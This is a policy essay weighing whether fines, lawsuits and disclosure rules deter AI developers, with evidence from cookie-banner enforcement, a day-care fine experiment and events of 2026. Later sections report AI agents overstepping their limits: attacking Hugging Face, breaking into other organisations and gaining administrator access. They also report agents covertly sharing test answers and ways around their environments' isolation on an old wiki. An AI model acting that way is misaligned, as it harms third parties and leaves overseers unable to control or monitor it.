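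The best evidence that a fine can work concerns cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. In December 2021 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making tracking harder to refuse than to accept. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google then changed its banner across the EU. The study examined archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. Compliance, measured by whether a banner had a "reject all" button, rose from 2.94% in 2018 but was still only 30.66% in 2024. It was higher in countries whose regulators took more action and gave more guidance, though this correlation doesn't show that the regulators caused the difference. One of the researchers works at the CNIL.

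Google's fine was less than 0.1% of its parent company's 2021 revenue, so its size alone probably does not explain the change. The CNIL had also ordered both companies to fix their banners within three months or pay €100,000 for each day of delay. The Commission cannot impose a daily penalty like this on AI model providers. The breach was also unusually easy to prove, because anyone visiting the website could see that the button was missing.

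Companies can also obey a ruling and look for another way to keep the revenue. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) reports that most websites comply quickly once a ruling declares a particular design unlawful. But it also found cookie paywalls, which make visitors choose between paying and accepting tracking, on 6.3% of EU websites, compared with 0.7% in the first study of them. The two samples differ, so the true increase may be smaller.

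### The day-care experiment

A well-known experiment suggests that a small fine can make behaviour worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. After counting late pick-ups for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. The researchers removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four centres never had one.

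| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have been punctual because they did not know what would happen if they were often late, then learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a small charge. Or they may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy.

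"A Fine Is a Price" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for lateness, and that lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. The study is only indirect evidence about AI developers, which are companies facing much larger penalties.

Other studies, however, suggest that fines reduce lateness. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) covers 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, where late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96 in the first year of a fine. The town had consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude children as a last resort. The study compares one year with the next, so it cannot show which of these features mattered. In *Is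 a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues), people in an online survey also expected to be late less often if they faced a fine. But they were predicting their own behaviour, and Simpson and colleagues found that studies of corporate crime based on people's own reports usually show stronger deterrence than studies based on official records.

The Haifa experiment is a poor guide to how large companies respond to fines. The parents knew the teachers they kept waiting, so a fine could displace their sense of obligation to them. A company's lawyers already treat many legal risks as costs, which leaves less sense of obligation to displace. Late parents were also certain to pay, while a developer that skips a test may never face a penalty.

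The first explanation applies more easily to SB 53, because its $1 million cap lets a developer know the most it could lose under that law for one violation. The cap is only 0.002% of OpenAI's annual revenue at a run rate of $50 billion. The 10-shekel day-care fine was about 0.015% of a year's gross pay for a parent on the average Israeli salary, so by this measure it was about seven times heavier. But the cap does not limit what a developer could lose under other laws, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

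### What developers did as the laws took effect

The timing of developers' new safety documents strongly suggests that the laws prompted them. Anthropic released its compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May, about three months before the Commission could fine model providers.

The fines are a less convincing explanation. Both companies had published voluntary safety frameworks in 2023, when no law required them to, so the new laws mainly changed the form of what they published. Writing a framework also takes little effort, and large business customers may ask for one anyway. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it, as the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI's missing risk levels suggest.

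Developers have also published documents under a law with no penalty clause of its own. AB 2013, another Californian law, has required developers since January 2026 to summarise the data they use to train their models. To enforce it, the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it takes trade secrets and compels speech. Sokhansanj describes the published summaries as general, OpenAI's particularly so. The law does not specify how much detail they need, so a developer can comply while revealing very little.

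The size of the possible fine does not explain which companies signed the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Act caps fines at the same percentage of revenue for every provider, whether or not it signs. Meta has far higher revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it faces a higher maximum fine, but it refused to sign and they agreed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic may have found signing easier because they already had similar frameworks.

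Lighter supervision was another reason to sign. Christoph argues that the Commission would give other companies a real incentive to join if it visibly questioned non-signatories more closely. He cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. Platforms, he says, took compliance more seriously once the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings, before it had fined anyone. But he gives no measurements, and the platforms also knew that fines could follow.

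### The pauses and the shelved release of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

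OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

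No fine preceded any of these decisions, but legal pressure did:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida sues OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users |
| Mid-July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains the power to fine model providers |
| 4 August | State attorneys general tell OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it can show that it is safe |
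| 18 August | OpenAI announces its two-week pause |
| 24–26 August | Alabama announces a subpoena, and the Commission sends its first information requests |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses its pauses |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces the wider pause |
| 28 September | News of the shelved release appears, and Florida asks a court to halt OpenAI's development of new models |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

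Publicity is only one possible cause. OpenAI announced its first pause two weeks after the attorneys general asked it to stop, although the pause may have been under way by then. A company that expects to be in court may also want to show a judge that it acted responsibly. The threat of fines could also have contributed, since the Commission had just gained the power to impose them.

The companies had reasons to pause that had nothing to do with regulators. California alleges that some agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, so the company was protecting itself as well as others. GPT-6.1 Astra might also have sold badly, because an agent that ignores its limits is a poor product. Pausing is less of a competitive disadvantage when a rival does the same, and OpenAI and Anthropic held back work during the same summer. OpenAI's August pause also did not stop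 it from launching GPT-6 Astra in early September.

Even so, OpenAI probably accepted costs far above the $1 million penalty cap in SB 53. On the assumptions used earlier, a two-week head start for a new model was worth about $48 million to OpenAI, and the company gave up a planned launch altogether.

### Whether the fines are simply too small

In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that a €1 million fine does not deter a company with billions in profit. He was writing about privacy law, before the EU adopted the GDPR. He quotes another legal scholar, Julia Black, who warns that "when compliance becomes a matter of risk management, non-compliance becomes an option." The New York legislators behind RAISE Act 2.0 appear to agree that current fines are too low.

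The arithmetic supports this view when a breach is profitable and hard to detect. The day-care experiments suggest that a token fine might be worse than none, though this is much less certain for companies. Meta's record €1.2 billion fine shows that even a penalty of that size does not guarantee a change in conduct.

But small fines can still be useful. The French cookie fines were tiny for Google, but it changed its banner, probably because it also faced a specific order and a daily penalty. ByteDance and Alibaba's withdrawal of companion features similarly suggests that a threat to market access can work when the fine is trivial. Zuiderveen Borgesius says that, to be deterred, a company must also believe it has a considerable chance of getting caught. He adds that some companies break the law because they do not understand it, and that better information may work better than punishment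 for them. Frontier developers are unlikely to be among these companies, because they have specialist lawyers and wrote many of the commitments themselves.

The pauses look like the strongest evidence against this position, since OpenAI and Anthropic made them without being fined, but they followed attacks that outsiders had noticed or would probably have heard about. If a developer quietly cuts a three-week evaluation to two days and nothing goes wrong, there may be no victim to complain and nothing for a journalist to report. Other pressures are weakest in that situation, so the size of the fine matters most.

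### Disclosure and pressure from outsiders

Another view is that the law should mainly make developers disclose what they know, and leave the public, customers, investors and courts to respond. In TIME in October 2024, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a version that relies more on informed outsiders than on large fines. They wanted developers to disclose new capabilities and publish their safety arguments, and whistleblowers to be protected.

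The pauses fit this view well, as does Simpson and colleagues' suggestion that the reputational damage from a prosecution, rather than the prosecution itself, may deter companies. If so, a lawsuit over a $1 million penalty could matter far more than the penalty, because it would show the evidence to customers and journalists.

Customers and investors have reacted less strongly than the theory would predict. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors after disclosing that its own models had broken into three organisations. Both companies might have done better without the incidents, but neither company's buyers abandoned it. Pressure from attorneys general, regulators and the press, rather than from customers or investors, plausibly contributed to the pauses.

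Disclosure also has to be accurate and reasonably complete. Capital reports that in September researchers, not OpenAI, revealed that thousands of the company's agents had been using an old German wiki to communicate. The agents posted some 18,000 messages over about six weeks, sharing answers and ways to get around the isolation of their test environments. A disclosure law would have revealed this only if it covered such incidents and OpenAI had noticed and reported this one. Lancieri concludes from privacy law that published policies are not enough to close information gaps. He recommends stronger whistleblower programmes and a role for private watchdogs that can fund themselves through litigation.

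A law that relies only on disclosure therefore still needs penalties for developers that withhold information or lie. Such a law may also be open to constitutional challenge. Sokhansanj considers xAI's free-speech arguments against AB 2013 difficult to win, but warns that if courts accepted them, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would also be in question.

### Whether heavier fines would lead to silence or delay

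Two warnings suggest that heavier fines could make developers less candid. The Tony Blair Institute warned about turning the UK's AI testers into a regulator, and Holden Karnofsky warned about the pressure to declare models safe, although the pressure he described came from Anthropic's own promises rather than from a fine.

The thinner framework Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 is some evidence that penalties make developers promise less, even at $1 million per violation. If the maximum were $100 million and a developer had a 10% chance of paying it, each promise it might break would carry an expected cost of up to $10 million, which it could avoid at no cost by leaving the promise out.

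This objection applies mainly to penalties for broken promises, and less to fines for failing to test. The EU's testing duty does not depend on what a developer has promised, and a developer that hides the results risks the same fine. A developer might still avoid looking for problems that the standard tests do not cover. In their review, Simpson and colleagues suggest that too much regulatory pressure makes some companies defiant, but they call this conjecture.

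The evidence on delay is also mixed. The research that Smith cited found more delayed releases in the EU than in the UK, but European privacy and competition law could explain the gap as well as the AI Act. When France fined Google over its cookie banner, the company changed the banner across the EU and kept its services in France.

A testing duty is also meant to cause some delay. If the prospect of a fine leads a developer to postpone a launch by two weeks to finish a biological-weapons evaluation, the fine has worked. Delay is harmful when a finished, adequately tested model stays off the market because its developer cannot tell what the regulator will accept. Clearer standards for an adequate test would reduce that kind of delay more directly than lower fines would.
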